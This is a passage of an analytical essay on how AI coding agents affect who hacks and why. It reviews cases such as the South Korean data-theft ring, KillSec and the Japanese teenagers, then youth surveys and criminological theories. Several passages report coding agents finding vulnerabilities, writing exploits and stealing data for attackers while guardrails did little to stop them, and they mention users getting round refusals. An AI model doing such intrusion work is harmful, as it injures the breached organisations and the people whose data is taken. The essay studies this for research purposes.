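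But he had spent three years from 2019 testing clients' defences for a security company, according to 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, a ZDNet Korea report. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) also reports that he learned hacking skills in that job. He is therefore a poor example of someone who used AI instead of learning to hack.

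He is a much better example of what AI can do for someone who already knows how to hack. The break-ins began in September 2025, and at first he manually ran tools that find website vulnerabilities. From late August 2026 he allegedly combined a coding agent with ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program that carries out penetration tests by itself. About 60 of the 90 victims date from the 40 or so days that followed, and the other 30 from the year or so before. His rate rose from around 2.5 victims a month to around 45.

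These numbers are rough and come from an accusation. Part of the increase may have come from his choice of targets, which became indiscriminate once he had the agent, since easy victims take less time with or without AI. The student arrested in 2014 had allegedly hacked about ten websites a month without AI. Still, most of an eighteenfold rise in one man's output is hard to explain without the agent.

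The entry model counts attackers but not how many attacks each one carries out. In this case, AI seems to have multiplied the number of attacks by slightly more than the factor of sixteen in the invented example, without adding an attacker or changing anyone's motive. If many people are like him, attacks could rise steeply while the number of attackers barely changes. The rise in incidents would then look like an influx of new attackers.

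The ring made almost no money from extortion. It demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 of its victims, but only one paid, and that payment of 300,000 won was less than a thousandth of the total demanded. AI had made stealing data much faster but had done little to make victims pay for its return, which supports the idea that the bottleneck for profit comes after the break-in.

### Agents in unknown hands

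The clearest account of a real novice comes from a case with no arrest. The security researchers OALABS recovered the entire working directory of an attacker who had broken into 14 organisations with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that the attacker's prompts were vague and showed little skill. The agents looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data, and the guardrails did little to stop them. The attacker did to real organisations roughly what RAND's researchers did in the laboratory with simple prompts.

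The attacker was worse at hiding, and left both an identity and a location in Addis Ababa in the logs. Novices who have never learned how investigators trace an attack may not know what to ask an agent to conceal, so those who break in could be unusually easy to find.

Much less is known about the people behind other campaigns. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites, for about $50 in AI usage per attack. Without the hacker's name or history, we can't tell whether they were a beginner or a professional saving time.

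It is also unclear whether an unskilled attacker was behind the attacks on South Korean banks in autumn 2026. Smalley reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026) that the attacks exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. The country's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI had made it easy to hack without specialised skills. That may well be true in general, but investigators had not identified the attacker. The security company CrowdStrike thought the evidence pointed to a Chinese speaker who wanted money. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that this person had run ARTEX with three different AI models in separate Claude Code sessions. Someone who can set that up has at least learned to use agents well.

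An attack can be mostly autonomous and still depend on a skilled person to succeed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker gave instructions over Telegram to an agent running on the DeepSeek model. The agent searched for vulnerable targets, fetched tools and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed impact came from break-ins that the attacker carried out by hand.

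### A ransomware gang allegedly run by a 16-year-old

KillSec is a ransomware group that has sold its services to other criminals since about 2024. Europol announced in autumn 2026 that investigators had identified a 16-year-old as its suspected administrator and main operator. Spanish police arrested him in Alicante. Another suspected developer turned 18 in August. Investigators have also identified a suspected negotiator and a suspected affiliate (a customer who carries out attacks with the group's tools). The investigation covers around 1,000 suspected attacks, about 500 of which appear to have succeeded.

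Investigators found that KillSec had used AI to help build and maintain its infrastructure and to identify victims, according to Lacsina's Gulf News report, *Police dismantle ransomware gang allegedly run by a 16-year-old*. The case therefore counts as AI-enabled, though nobody has shown that the group would have failed without AI. The alleged leader's age alone would not make this an AI case, since Mudd was no older when he created his booter.

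The maintenance is notable because booter operators quit out of boredom with that work. Unlike the South Korean ring, KillSec also obtained substantial payments in some cases. It had a negotiator, affiliates and a website for publishing stolen files, so it was organised to make money from break-ins whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

The table sets out what each suspect allegedly did. "Unclear" marks details that the public accounts leave open, and ages are those at arrest.

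| Case | Age | Prior skill | What the AI did | Stated motive | Alleged damage | Legal position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten Mobile, Japan | 14, 15 and 16 | Unclear; the eldest led the programming | Helped make a program to take out phone lines | Attention, for one of the boys | About 2,500 lines, sold for ¥7.5 million | Arrested; admitted it, according to police sources | The Japan Times |
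| Kaikatsu Club, Japan | 17 | Programmer since childhood; competition award | Helped write and modify the program | Fun of finding vulnerabilities | 7.25 million sets of member data | Admitted it; juvenile court hearing under way in July 2026 | Jiji Press |
| Kaikatsu Club, second suspect | 18 | Self-taught programmer; third in a competition | Helped the first boy make the program he used | Unclear | App functions suspended | Arrested; denies parts | Jiji Press |
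| Bandai Channel, Japan | 15 | Programmer since childhood; found the flaw himself | Helped make the program, by his account by speeding up his own code | Many accounts he could log into; no grudge | 46,812 accounts cancelled | Arrested; admitted it | Tuoi Tre News |
| Data theft ring, South Korea | 32 (ringleader) | Three years of penetration testing | Broke into 60 of about 90 victims | Unclear; the ring demanded ransoms | 8.2 million pieces of data | In detention; referred to prosecutors | 박 |
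| KillSec, Europe | 16 (suspected operator) | Unclear | Helped run infrastructure and pick victims | Unclear; the group demanded ransoms | About 500 successful attacks | Provisionally arrested; not convicted | Lacsina |
| 14 organisations | Unclear | Low, judging by the prompts | Nearly all the technical work | Unclear | Sensitive data stolen | Unclear | TechRadar |
| Over 100 company websites | Unclear | Unclear | Ran the break-ins | Unclear | Over 100 sites breached | Unclear | IBTimes UK |

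### Motives, ages and who gets caught

The motives look much the same in both periods. The Kaikatsu boy, who reported his attack live, seems to have been showing off, as the TalkTalk boy was to his friends. The Rakuten boys, like the booter operators, wanted both money and recognition. There is no sign in these cases that AI has created a new kind of motive.

However, none of the AI suspects seems to have been settling a score in a game, which was a motive for some earlier attackers, and the Bandai boy specifically denied having a grudge. This is probably because someone who wants to knock an opponent offline doesn't need an AI agent when a booter is cheaper and simpler. AI is more useful to people who want something booters never sold, such as a way to break into a system and steal data. Someone who wants to impress friends can therefore do more damage than before, since the theft of 7 million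 membership records can't be undone, whereas a booter's victim gets the connection back when the attack stops.

Age is harder to judge. Teenagers dominate the upper half of the table, as they did among the script users and booter operators, so the table shows no shift towards younger attackers. But a single police force made all of the Japanese arrests, and it may be good at catching teenagers or keen to publicise those arrests. We know least about the suspects who haven't been arrested, and they could be any age. Journalists also prefer to cover 15-year-old suspects over 32-year-olds, and attacks that used ChatGPT over those that didn't.

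The prior skill column shows that most of the suspects whose skill is known had plenty, and only the attacker in Addis Ababa looks like a novice. Novices who break in are probably easier to catch, as the recovered logs suggest, so arrests ought to contain too many of them. But novices who try and fail leave nothing for a company to report, so they never appear at all. The shortage of novices among those arrested is therefore moderate evidence that most of the successful AI-enabled attackers up to 2025 already had some skill, but very weak evidence of how many unskilled people tried.

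Boasting similarly distorts the record of motives. Someone who announces an attack on social media is easier to identify than someone who quietly sells the data, so arrests will over-represent people who wanted attention. Suspects' statements to the police are not entirely reliable either, since "it was fun" may sound more forgivable than "I wanted the money".

The South Korean case gives some idea of how much goes unreported. Only 15 of the roughly 90 victims had come forward, and police learned of the rest while investigating the ring. Without that investigation, five out of six of those break-ins might never have been counted. Customers of criminal services are even less visible. The operation that warned 75,000 booter users in April 2026 led to four arrests.

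The most serious gap comes from how long investigations take. Eight months passed between the Bandai attack and the arrest for it. After the Kaikatsu attack, the first arrest took nearly eleven months and the second almost eighteen. The South Korean police were much quicker, but they had been investigating the ring since June, before its alleged leader turned to AI in earnest. The Japanese cases in the table all involved chatbots, which gave novices little help at the time. At the Japanese pace, a teenager with no skills who first tried an agent in the spring of 2026 would be arrested between the end of that year and the autumn of 2027.

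## Which young people hack, and what do they want from it?

Arrests reveal only the hackers police catch, so criminologists also ask teenagers what they have done. In *Intention to Hack?*, Aiken and colleagues (2024) report an anonymous online survey of 16- to 19-year-olds in nine European countries, which they ran in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Of the 7,974 participants, 3,985 answered the questions about hacking. About one in six of these (16.34%) said they had hacked at least once. Most of those who had hacked said they did it rarely, and only 80 people, or 2% of those who answered, did it often or very often.

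The broad definition of hacking explains much of this. Aiken and colleagues told respondents that it meant "the unauthorised access and use of computer systems", from breaking into a system to getting into someone's social media account. That covers both a boy who guesses his sister's Instagram password and one who steals seven million customer records.

Broader definitions give much higher rates. Nearly half of the full sample admitted to some form of cybercrime, which New America describes as including hate speech and money muling (moving stolen money for someone else). WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, regularly surveys young people about their offences. In its *Self-reported offending* (2021), about a fifth of 12- to 18-year-olds reported a cybercrime. When WODC questioned children under 12 in 2023, only 3% reported one, usually logging in to someone's account without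 permission.

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues | Ages 16–19, nine countries, 2021 | Hacking, ever | 16.3% |
| Aiken and colleagues | The same people | Hacking often or very often | 2.0% |
| Aiken and colleagues | The full sample | Any cybercrime | 47.8% |
| Aiken and colleagues | The full sample | Any cybercrime, or deviant or risky behaviour online | 69.1% |
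| WODC | Ages 12–18, Netherlands, 2020 | Any cybercrime | 20.7% |
| WODC | Under 12, Netherlands, 2023 | Any cybercrime | 3% |

An earlier academic study that Aiken and colleagues cite defined hacking in much the same way but found a lower rate, 9.3%. Aiken and colleagues suggest that teenagers may admit more in an anonymous online survey than in person, or that hacking grew during the pandemic. They also recruited from a research agency's existing panels, and teenagers who sign up to answer surveys may not be typical. The count of 80 frequent hackers is especially sensitive to false answers. If 1% of respondents ticked extreme answers as a joke, they would make up 40 of the 80.

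The invented example at the start assumed that 2% of young people were willing to attack. The survey found that 2% hack often, but this doesn't confirm the assumption, because those people are able as well as willing, and much of what they do may be trivial. The missing number is how many teenagers would like to hack but can't. Aiken and colleagues could estimate it from their data, since they asked about both intention to hack and confidence in being able to, but they report only how the answers relate to each other, not how many people intended to hack but doubted they could.

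### Does hacking take self-control?

Low self-control is the best-known explanation of why some people commit crimes and others don't. Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi proposed in 1990 that crime tempts everyone and that self-control holds most people back. In their account, people with little self-control are impulsive and short-sighted, take risks, and prefer simple tasks.

*Juvenile Hackers* (Back, Soor and LaPrade, 2018) tested the link between low self-control and hacking among school pupils in the United States, Venezuela, Russia and five other European countries. *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* (2024) summarises the results, reporting that among 18,985 young people, low self-control raised the likelihood of hacking in every country, by between 37% and 86%. The percentages depend on the scale used to measure self-control, so the consistency across eight countries matters more than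 any single figure.

Aiken and colleagues, by contrast, measured one component of low self-control, the taste for risk, and found no direct link with hacking or the intention to hack. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because their model also included offline offences such as theft. If risk-takers hack for the same reasons that they break other rules, their taste for risk would explain little more about hacking once the model accounts for those other offences.

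A harder problem for the theory is that learning to hack takes months of reading and failed attempts, so an impulsive person should give up. In *The general theory of crime and computer hacking*, Bossler and Burruss (2011) found that college students who had no hackers to learn from needed relatively high self-control to hack. But impulsive students were more likely to associate with people who hacked and to learn from them. Low self-control could therefore push a student towards hacking through friends while making it harder to learn alone.

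The role of patience here is an inference, and a better test would measure technical skill directly. Bossler, Burruss and Holt (2012) also warned that the relationships in earlier research might be an artefact of the data, and set out to repeat the analysis with juveniles and a fuller measure of learning from peers. The idea still makes sense, because a friend who hands over a working script and explains how to run it saves an impulsive person the tedious part. An AI agent now does the same for someone with no such friend.

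This suggests that AI agents will increase the share of young attackers who are impulsive. Take 10,000 impulsive teenagers and 10,000 patient ones, again with invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of the impulsive group and 2% of the patient group are willing to attack a company, but that only 5% of the willing impulsive teenagers ever learn how, compared with 50% of the willing patient ones. That gives 50 impulsive attackers and 100 patient ones. If an agent then makes 80% of the willing teenagers in each group able to attack, without making any more of them willing, there are 800 impulsive attackers and 160 patient ones. The impulsive share rises from a third to five-sixths.

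If this is right, people who attack with AI should resemble ordinary delinquents more than earlier hackers did. They should have committed more offences of other kinds, and have less self-control and less interest in computers. They should also be less likely to think about the consequences of an attack, which may make them harder to deter.

The prediction could be wrong for three reasons. Using an agent still takes some patience, since a user may have to install it, get round refusals and try again when it gets stuck. Scripts and booters removed the need for patience in simple attacks years ago, so those attacks may show little further change. And hackers may already have been ordinary delinquents. *Verschillen crackers van andere criminelen?* (Ruiter and Bernaards, 2013) compared hacking suspects with other suspects in Dutch police records from 1996 to 2009 and found them quite similar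 in background and criminal career.

However, police records probably exaggerate the similarity between young hackers and other young offenders, because impulsive hackers are easier to catch and people with a record get more police attention. Rokven, Weijters and colleagues avoided this problem in *Juvenile Delinquency in the Virtual World* by asking a national sample of Dutch 12- to 17-year-olds about their offences. They concluded that young people who committed only cyber-dependent crimes were a distinct group, and that those who offended both online and offline had the most risk factors. As AI lowers the skill needed to hack, the distinct group should become a smaller share of young hackers.

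There are already signs of mixing. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2024* (2024) describes suspects, some of them juveniles, who also had weapons or explosives. Computer Crime Research Center's *Cybercrime suspects often young, increasingly armed* (2024) reports that Koen Hermans, the national cybercrime prosecutor, said boys of 16 and 17 from the drug trade had discovered cybercrime as a way to make quick money and bought everything they needed. But his example was call scripts, which are used for fraud, and fraud never required much technical skill. The Japanese teenagers described earlier are evidence against mixing, since several had programmed since childhood, but they used chatbots and not agents.

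Researchers could test this prediction with repeated surveys that measure young people's self-control on a standard scale and ask when they first hacked, whether an AI did most of the hacking, what other offences they had committed and how well they could program. If the prediction is right, people who started after agents became common will have lower self-control than those who started before, and hacking will correlate more strongly with theft and vandalism and less strongly with programming skill. WODC could add these questions to its surveys, which go back to 2005. Police could run a cruder test by tracking how many hacking suspects have earlier, unrelated offences, though a change in whom they investigate could produce the same trend.

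### Family, school and friends

Hirschi argued in 1969 that people with weak social bonds to conventional society have less to lose by offending. These bonds are attachment to other people, commitment to goals such as a career, involvement in conventional activities, and belief in shared rules. Back and colleagues found only partial support for this theory among young hackers.

School and work may be part of the reason. In the Netherlands, people commit fewer traditional crimes when they are in work or education, but cyber-offending shows no significant link with either. VU Amsterdam's *ICT students exhibit both positive and negative online behaviour* (2022) reports that many Dutch IT students commit cybercrime. A computing course keeps students busy and gives them a future to protect, but it also gives them the knowledge and equipment for an attack. If AI gives everyone that knowledge, computing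 students should lose their head start, and education may begin to protect against cybercrime as it does against burglary.

Social learning theory holds that people learn crime from others, who pass on methods, excuses and approval. Friends seem to matter, and *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* cites research that links hacking to peer involvement. But a teenager who hacks may choose friends who hack, so the friendships could be a result of the hacking. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to follow whole groups of friends over time, as Weulen Kranenbarg, van der Toolen and Weerman (2022) did with a relatively high-risk Dutch sample in *Understanding cybercriminal behaviour among young people*. *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* credits Weulen Kranenbarg's research with the finding that young people who commit cyber-dependent offences do not pick friends for their shared delinquency.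 This makes it more plausible that friends influence hacking, but it counts against the idea that young hackers go looking for a gang.

### What the planned behaviour model adds

Aiken and colleagues combined many of these factors in one model, based on the theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, people act on intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, what they think family and friends would make of it, and how easy they expect it to be. That last factor, called perceived behavioural control, is the closest the survey comes to measuring the skill barrier. Respondents answered three questions about how confident they were that they could hack.

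The model accounts for 38.8% of the variation in intention to hack and 33.6% of the variation in hacking itself, which is good for a survey of behaviour but leaves about two-thirds of the variation in hacking unexplained. Each link in the model has a standardised coefficient. A coefficient of 0.2 means people one standard deviation higher on a factor are on average 0.2 standard deviations higher on the outcome, with the other factors held constant.

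A factor can also affect hacking indirectly, for instance when confidence makes someone intend to hack and that intention leads to hacking. The totals below come from multiplying the published coefficients along each such path and adding the products, counting non-significant links as zero.

| Factor | Direct link with hacking | Total link with hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to hack | 0.43 | 0.43 |
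| Offline delinquency | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Confidence in being able to hack | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Parents' perceived approval | None | 0.14 |
| Favourable attitude to hacking | None | 0.06 |
| Friends' perceived approval | None | 0.06 |
| Risk-seeking | None | 0.05 |

Apart from intention, offline delinquency has the strongest link with hacking. So young hackers already resembled ordinary delinquents to some degree in 2021, at least if hacking includes getting into someone's social media account. Aiken and colleagues see little sharp division between online and offline crime.

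Confidence comes next, and about a third of its total effect works by raising the intention to hack. People who think they can hack are also more inclined to, so the willing and the able are hard to separate cleanly. This fits the row of the invented table in which easier attacks raise the willing share from 2% to 3%. An AI system could make a teenager more willing to hack before it helps with any attack, if the teenager believes it would help.

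Parents' approval matters more than friends' approval, which is surprising because people associate hacking with online friends. Aiken and colleagues suggest educating parents about online risk. But few parents discuss hacking with their children, so teenagers who hack may assume their parents wouldn't mind.

The same doubt applies to the whole model. Everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, so the researchers compared people's present intentions with their past hacking. Somebody who has hacked successfully will probably feel more confident and more inclined to do it again. The 33.6% figure therefore describes how well the answers fit together, and the model might do much worse at predicting who will hack next year. Testing that would require surveying the same people again later.

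Boys consistently report more hacking than girls. *Examining the Role of Power-Control Theory and Self-Control*, which uses the Second International Self-Report of Delinquency study, describes the gender gap as particularly large for hacking compared with other cybercrime. In the nine-country survey, boys also reported more offline delinquency and more confidence that they could hack. AI should narrow the gap if confidence and technical experience account for much of it, but if it comes from boys' greater willingness to break rules, it should stay about as wide as it is for other crimes.

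### What young hackers want

Back and colleagues list six motives from earlier work: revenge, exposure, political activism, ego, money and entertainment. Exposure and ego are both forms of status, and the list leaves out the wish to belong to a group. Most cases involve several motives, but separating them is still useful because AI makes some easier to satisfy and may make others harder to satisfy.

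AI could make hacking less enjoyable for young people who do it out of curiosity. *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* is based on interviews with ten current or former criminal hackers, all men. Many had been quiet children who liked toys they could take apart and put back together. They kept hacking partly for the challenge and a sense of control over the machine. An AI agent that finds the security hole and writes the code to exploit it takes over the enjoyable part. Some curious people will enjoy directing an agent instead, but those who want the puzzle have a reason to hack by hand.

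How much status a young hacker gains from an AI-enabled attack depends on the audience. Experienced hackers may sneer at an attack carried out by an AI, as forum members sneered at AI-written posts, but classmates and newspaper readers are unlikely to care how it was done. Back and colleagues describe hackers who pick famous targets to get as much media coverage as possible. A beginner with an AI agent could now hope for that kind of attention without impressing other hackers.

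The wish to belong may be widespread, but the figures for it are poorly supported. New America states that belonging is one of the main motivations in 55% to 75% of cases, and that 80% to 90% of young offenders act without ideology or organised sponsorship. It gives no source for either range. One of the ten interviewees saw "socializing as a bit of an inconvenience", and many of the others had also preferred being alone as children. Lonely children may look for company online, but interviews with ten volunteers, recruited largely through hacker forums, can't show how many do.

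A grievance is different because it tends to fade. A pupil who is furious with a teacher on Monday will probably calm down long before they could learn to break into the school's network, but AI shortens that learning to an afternoon. Booters removed the same delay for gamers who wanted to knock an opponent offline, and many gamers used them. Grievance therefore seems the motive most likely to produce attackers who would never have attacked without easier tools, though the AI cases so far don't include a clear example.

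Money attracts people like the boys from the drug trade, who don't care how they make it. They have little reason to choose hacking over fraud unless it pays better, and AI has helped less with cashing out than with the hacking itself.

Ideology appears to be a less common motive among young hackers, but a war or political conflict can quickly change that. In May 2025, Indian police arrested 18-year-old Jasim Shahnawaz Ansari over attacks on more than 50 government bodies. According to New America, he belonged to a Telegram group called AnonSec and used denial-of-service software from the code-sharing site GitHub. The IT Army of Ukraine, which formed in 2022 after a call by a government minister, has attracted contributors of all ages from other countries. Its supporters needed a cause and software they could download, and many would not think of themselves as criminals.

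### When hackers start and stop

For most crimes, the share of people who offend rises through the teens, peaks between 15 and 19, and then falls. Hacking seems to follow a similar curve. Aiken and colleagues note that people referred to the UK's National Crime Agency for cybercrime have included children as young as nine, with a median age of 15. Back and colleagues cite a 1994 argument that most hackers start between 11 and 18 and lose interest by their early twenties.

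Police data conflict on the age of cybercrime offenders. New America puts the average age of arrest for cybercrime at 19, compared with 37 for all crimes in the United States. Half of Dutch cybercrime suspects are under 25. But the security company Orange Cyberdefense analysed 418 publicly announced law enforcement actions from 2021 to mid-2025 and found that people aged 35 to 44 made up the largest share of cases, at 37% (CSO Online, 2026).

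These findings can all be accurate. Police forces announce their biggest cases, which tend to involve money and organisation, and adults are better placed to run a criminal business. Surveys mostly pick up the far more common small offences of teenagers. Long investigations also make offenders look older, but a delay of a year or two is too short to explain the gap between teenagers and 40-year-olds. Surveys are therefore the better source for estimating how many people will try an attack, but estimates of financial damage should give more weight to middle-aged offenders.

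Red Hot Cyber's *Digital Crime Among Teenagers* (2025) states that about 4% of young offenders continue to commit digital crimes after the age of 20. It attributes the analysis to the Dutch House of Representatives, but the House only received it. The company Atlas Research did the work for WODC, according to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), a letter to parliament.

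That report, *Jong op het verkeerde pad* by Middeldorp, Veldkamp and colleagues (2025), is about what youth crime costs society. It in turn took the 4% from Ruiter and Bernaards, who had used official records on 323 criminal hackers. For 76% of them, criminal activity peaked at around age 20 and then declined. About 4% still had a raised chance of committing crime at a later age.

The original finding is much weaker than news reports suggested. An offender whose activity peaks at 20 and then declines is still offending at 21, so the study does not show that 96% stop by that age. The two groups add up to only 80%, which leaves a fifth of the hackers unaccounted for. The later offences could be any crime, not necessarily hacking. The 4% is about 13 of 323 people, all of whom Dutch police had identified as suspects by 2009. Police catch very few hackers, so someone who hacked skilfully for decades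 might never have entered the data. It is reasonable to conclude that most young hackers whom police catch offend less as they get older, but the 4% figure is too weak to plan around.

Middeldorp and colleagues suggest that the few who keep hacking may do so because their skills grow more complex and because technology itself interests them. If so, people who attack with AI and have no interest in technology should give up sooner, once the novelty wears off or they get a girlfriend or a job. But AI could also make it easier to return. A hacker who stopped at 20 used to have to relearn the tools before starting again. Using an AI agent takes no practice, so a 30-year-old with a new grievance could start again the same evening. Nobody has followed AI users for long enough to know which effect is larger.

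### Does a group decide who takes part?

New America argues that social endorsement has replaced skill as the limit on cybercrime. In its account, once people can rent an attack as a service and AI helps them use it, a newcomer's progress depends less on learning than on whether a group recruits and keeps them. Reliable recruits get a role, which may be technical or may involve deceiving victims or recruiting others. Public praise strengthens their attachment to the group, and their tasks become more serious.

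Lapsus$, which broke into companies such as Microsoft, included several teenagers and relied on trickery as well as hacking. Scattered Spider, made up largely of teenagers, combined people with various levels of skill. A member who can't program can still be useful by talking a helpdesk into resetting a password, but only if the group trusts them. This fits the finding by Hughes and colleagues that newcomers to forums want company as well as knowledge.

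New America's method favours its conclusion that admission to groups limits attacks, because anyone who watches forums will see people joining groups. A teenager working alone with a coding agent doesn't need anyone to vouch for them, so the method can miss them. Evidence that groups choose their members also doesn't show that admission is the limit. If it were, attacks would rise when groups admitted more people, and rejected applicants would give up instead of attacking on their own.

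The known AI cases don't support a general rule. Nothing in the public account of the attacker in Addis Ababa suggests a group, and the published reports on the Bandai case describe a boy acting alone. KillSec was a group, but if the allegation that a 16-year-old operated it is true, he was in a position to admit others rather than needing to be admitted himself.

A closed group controls access to buyers, negotiators, stolen passwords and people who can launder money. Admission could therefore be the tightest limit on profitable crime, where AI has helped least, but have little effect on a teenager who wants to break into one company and tell their friends. Police can test this whenever they shut down a major forum. If New America is right, attacks by young people should fall until the groups re-form. But if attacks by people with no history on any forum keep growing, the need to join a group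 was not holding those people back.

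## What does routine activity theory predict when a tool supplies the skill?

Routine activity theory starts from the situation in which a crime happens, rather than from the offender's self-control, friends or groups. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed it in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979) to explain why reported rates of robbery and burglary in the United States had at least tripled between 1960 and 1975. Explanations based on deprivation would have predicted a fall in theft, because poverty had fallen during the 1960s and more young people were finishing school.

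Cohen and Felson answered that daily life had changed. More women went out to work and more people lived alone, so the share of homes empty at eight in the morning rose by almost half between 1960 and 1971. Valuable goods had also become easier to carry. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. Burglars therefore had more opportunities to steal, even if they were no greedier than before.

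### Is ability part of the theory?

Under routine activity theory, a crime requires a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. In the original wording, a likely offender must have "both criminal inclinations and the ability to carry out those inclinations". AI can therefore turn more people into likely offenders by supplying the ability, even if nobody's inclinations change.

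Later versions of the theory often left out the offender's capability. The textbook examples in Sutton (2018), *Routine Activity Theory's 'Mindless' Chemistry Meme masquerades as a theory of crime*, mostly refer to a "likely" or "motivated" offender, and only occasionally to a "capable and motivated" one. Someone who knew only the "motivated offender" version might conclude that AI doesn't affect the first element, the offender.

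Cohen and Felson paid little attention to offenders' ability. Carrying a television out of an empty house takes little skill, so they could reasonably hold ability fixed while targets and guardians changed. They did observe that cars, power tools and telephones, all made for legitimate purposes, can help offenders as well as people protecting their property. AI agents can do the same. A student who keeps a coding agent on a laptop for coursework already has it available when tempted to misuse it. This is a change in routine activities much like the one that left houses empty in the 1960s.

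Sutton's main complaint is that the three elements are a truism. Nobody can be sure that a target was suitable, or that no guardian was capable, until the crime has succeeded, so the elements describe a completed crime without explaining it. They also leave out failed attempts. He lists 100 publications that present the elements as a cause of crime, including one of his own.

This is a fair criticism of the textbook summary but less so of the 1979 paper, because researchers can count empty homes before any burglary happens. A prediction about AI likewise requires researchers to measure ability in advance, for instance by giving people a tool and a practice target as RAND did, instead of inferring it from who succeeded. They would also have to count failed attempts, since a chatbot can convince a teenager that an attack will work when it won't.

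### What the offender brings

In *Going equipped*, Ekblom and Tilley (2000) developed the theory's account of the offender by arguing that offenders can exploit an opportunity only if they have the resources to do so. Criminologists had long studied resources, but mainly to understand motives, as when a lack of money gives somebody a reason to steal. Ekblom and Tilley wanted them to ask what resources a crime requires, who has them, and how social and technical change spreads them.

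On this view, an opportunity depends on the person as well as the target. A server with a known security flaw is an opportunity only for people who can exploit the flaw. Once an AI agent can exploit it on request, the server becomes a suitable target for far more people, even though the server itself has not changed. AI thus changes two of the theory's elements, the offender and the target, but the target becomes more suitable only because offenders have become more able. Treating these as two separate causes of rising crime would count the same change twice.

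An AI agent supplies technical knowledge and tools, but not nerve or a buyer for stolen data, so extortionists like the South Korean ring still need something it doesn't provide.

If Ekblom and Tilley are right, AI should increase attacks most on poorly protected targets that had escaped only because few people knew how to attack them. It should make little difference to crimes that never required skill.

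### Does the theory work online?

Cohen and Felson were thinking of crime in physical places such as streets and houses. In a 2005 article reprinted in *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (2017), Majid Yar asked whether their theory also fits crime on the internet. He concluded that its core concepts can be adapted, but that differences between physical and online settings limit its usefulness. The main difficulty is that the theory requires offender and target to meet in one place at one time. According to the summary of his argument in *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime* (Miró-Llinares and Moneva, 2020), online spaces are volatile, no distance separates them, and activity in them doesn't follow an orderly timetable.

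Miró-Llinares and Moneva reply that offender and target still have to meet, though not necessarily at the same moment. A phishing email can wait in an inbox for days, but the fraud cannot succeed until the victim opens it. They call the settings for these meetings "cyber places", which, like streets, differ in who can enter, how busy they are and how easily people can see what others are doing. Meetings may even become more common online, because an offender can set a trap and leave it running. An AI agent can also work through a list of targets without supervision.

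The reply preserves the idea of convergence, but Yar's point about distance still matters. Distance protects a house in Leeds from nearly all the world's burglars, but it doesn't protect a server there. The server was protected partly because most people didn't know how to break in. As AI removes that protection, the server's security depends more on guardians and on whether people want to attack it.

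The empirical tests are less encouraging for the theory. Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, studied who fell victim to six kinds of cybercrime in a sample of 9,161 people. Online visibility clearly played a role. Accessibility and personal guardianship, meaning people's own knowledge and caution, gave mixed results. The target's value and technical guardianship, such as protective software, had almost no effect.

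The result for value makes sense if attackers automate their work and attack whoever responds. The result for technical guardianship is harder to reconcile with the theory, which depends on guardians making a difference. It may be partly an artefact, because people often install protection after an attack, and a one-time survey can then make the protection look useless.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* (2022) reports inconsistent findings across the field. *Routine citizen Internet practices and cyber victimization*, a survey in Virginia, partly supports the theory but concludes that time spent online is a poor indicator of exposure to offenders.

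All of this research is about victims, as is a more recent Austrian survey, *Cybercrime Victimisation and Categorization* (Huber, Pospisil and colleagues, 2025). These studies help explain who gets attacked but reveal little about who attacks. Holt and colleagues point out in *An Examination of Motivation and Routine Activity Theory to Account for Cyberattacks* that such studies largely treat motivation as a constant. Victim studies therefore can't show whether motivation now limits the number of attacks.

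There is much less research on young offenders. Savka (2025), in *Primary drivers for teenagers' illegal hacking, as evidenced by criminological literature*, searched for work published since 2020 and found ten studies that met her criteria. Half used the same survey from 2005 to 2007, when few teenagers had a smartphone. Seven of the ten linked hacking to opportunity, in the form of unrestricted access to devices, time online, piracy or gaming.

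The studies disagreed about whether technical skill makes teenagers more willing to hack, because some hacking, such as guessing a password, takes hardly any skill. Savka suggests that the simplicity of the crime matters more than the hacker's ability, but she infers this from the disagreement between studies, and nobody has tested it directly. If she is right, AI could tempt people to hack by making harder attacks simple.

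### A pupil who wants to see the school's records

Schools are a useful place to look for AI's effect because many school data breaches required little skill and no AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, analysed 215 data breaches that insiders caused in the education sector between January 2022 and August 2024. According to the ICO's *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025), students caused 57% of them, or about 123.

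Stolen login details accounted for 30% of the 215 incidents (about 65), and students were responsible for 97% of those. This means about half of the student incidents involved a stolen login. Typically, the student had guessed a weak password or found it on a scrap of paper. Only 5% of all the incidents (about 11) involved sophisticated techniques for getting past security.

Suppose a pupil wants to get into the school's records system. The table compares using a teacher's password with breaking in, before and after AI.

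| Element | Teacher's password | Break-in without AI | Break-in with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination | Enough for a few minutes' effort | Enough to last through learning the technique | Enough for an evening's effort |
| Ability | Can read a sticky note or guess a password | Can find the right tools and make them work | Can describe the goal and get round refusals |
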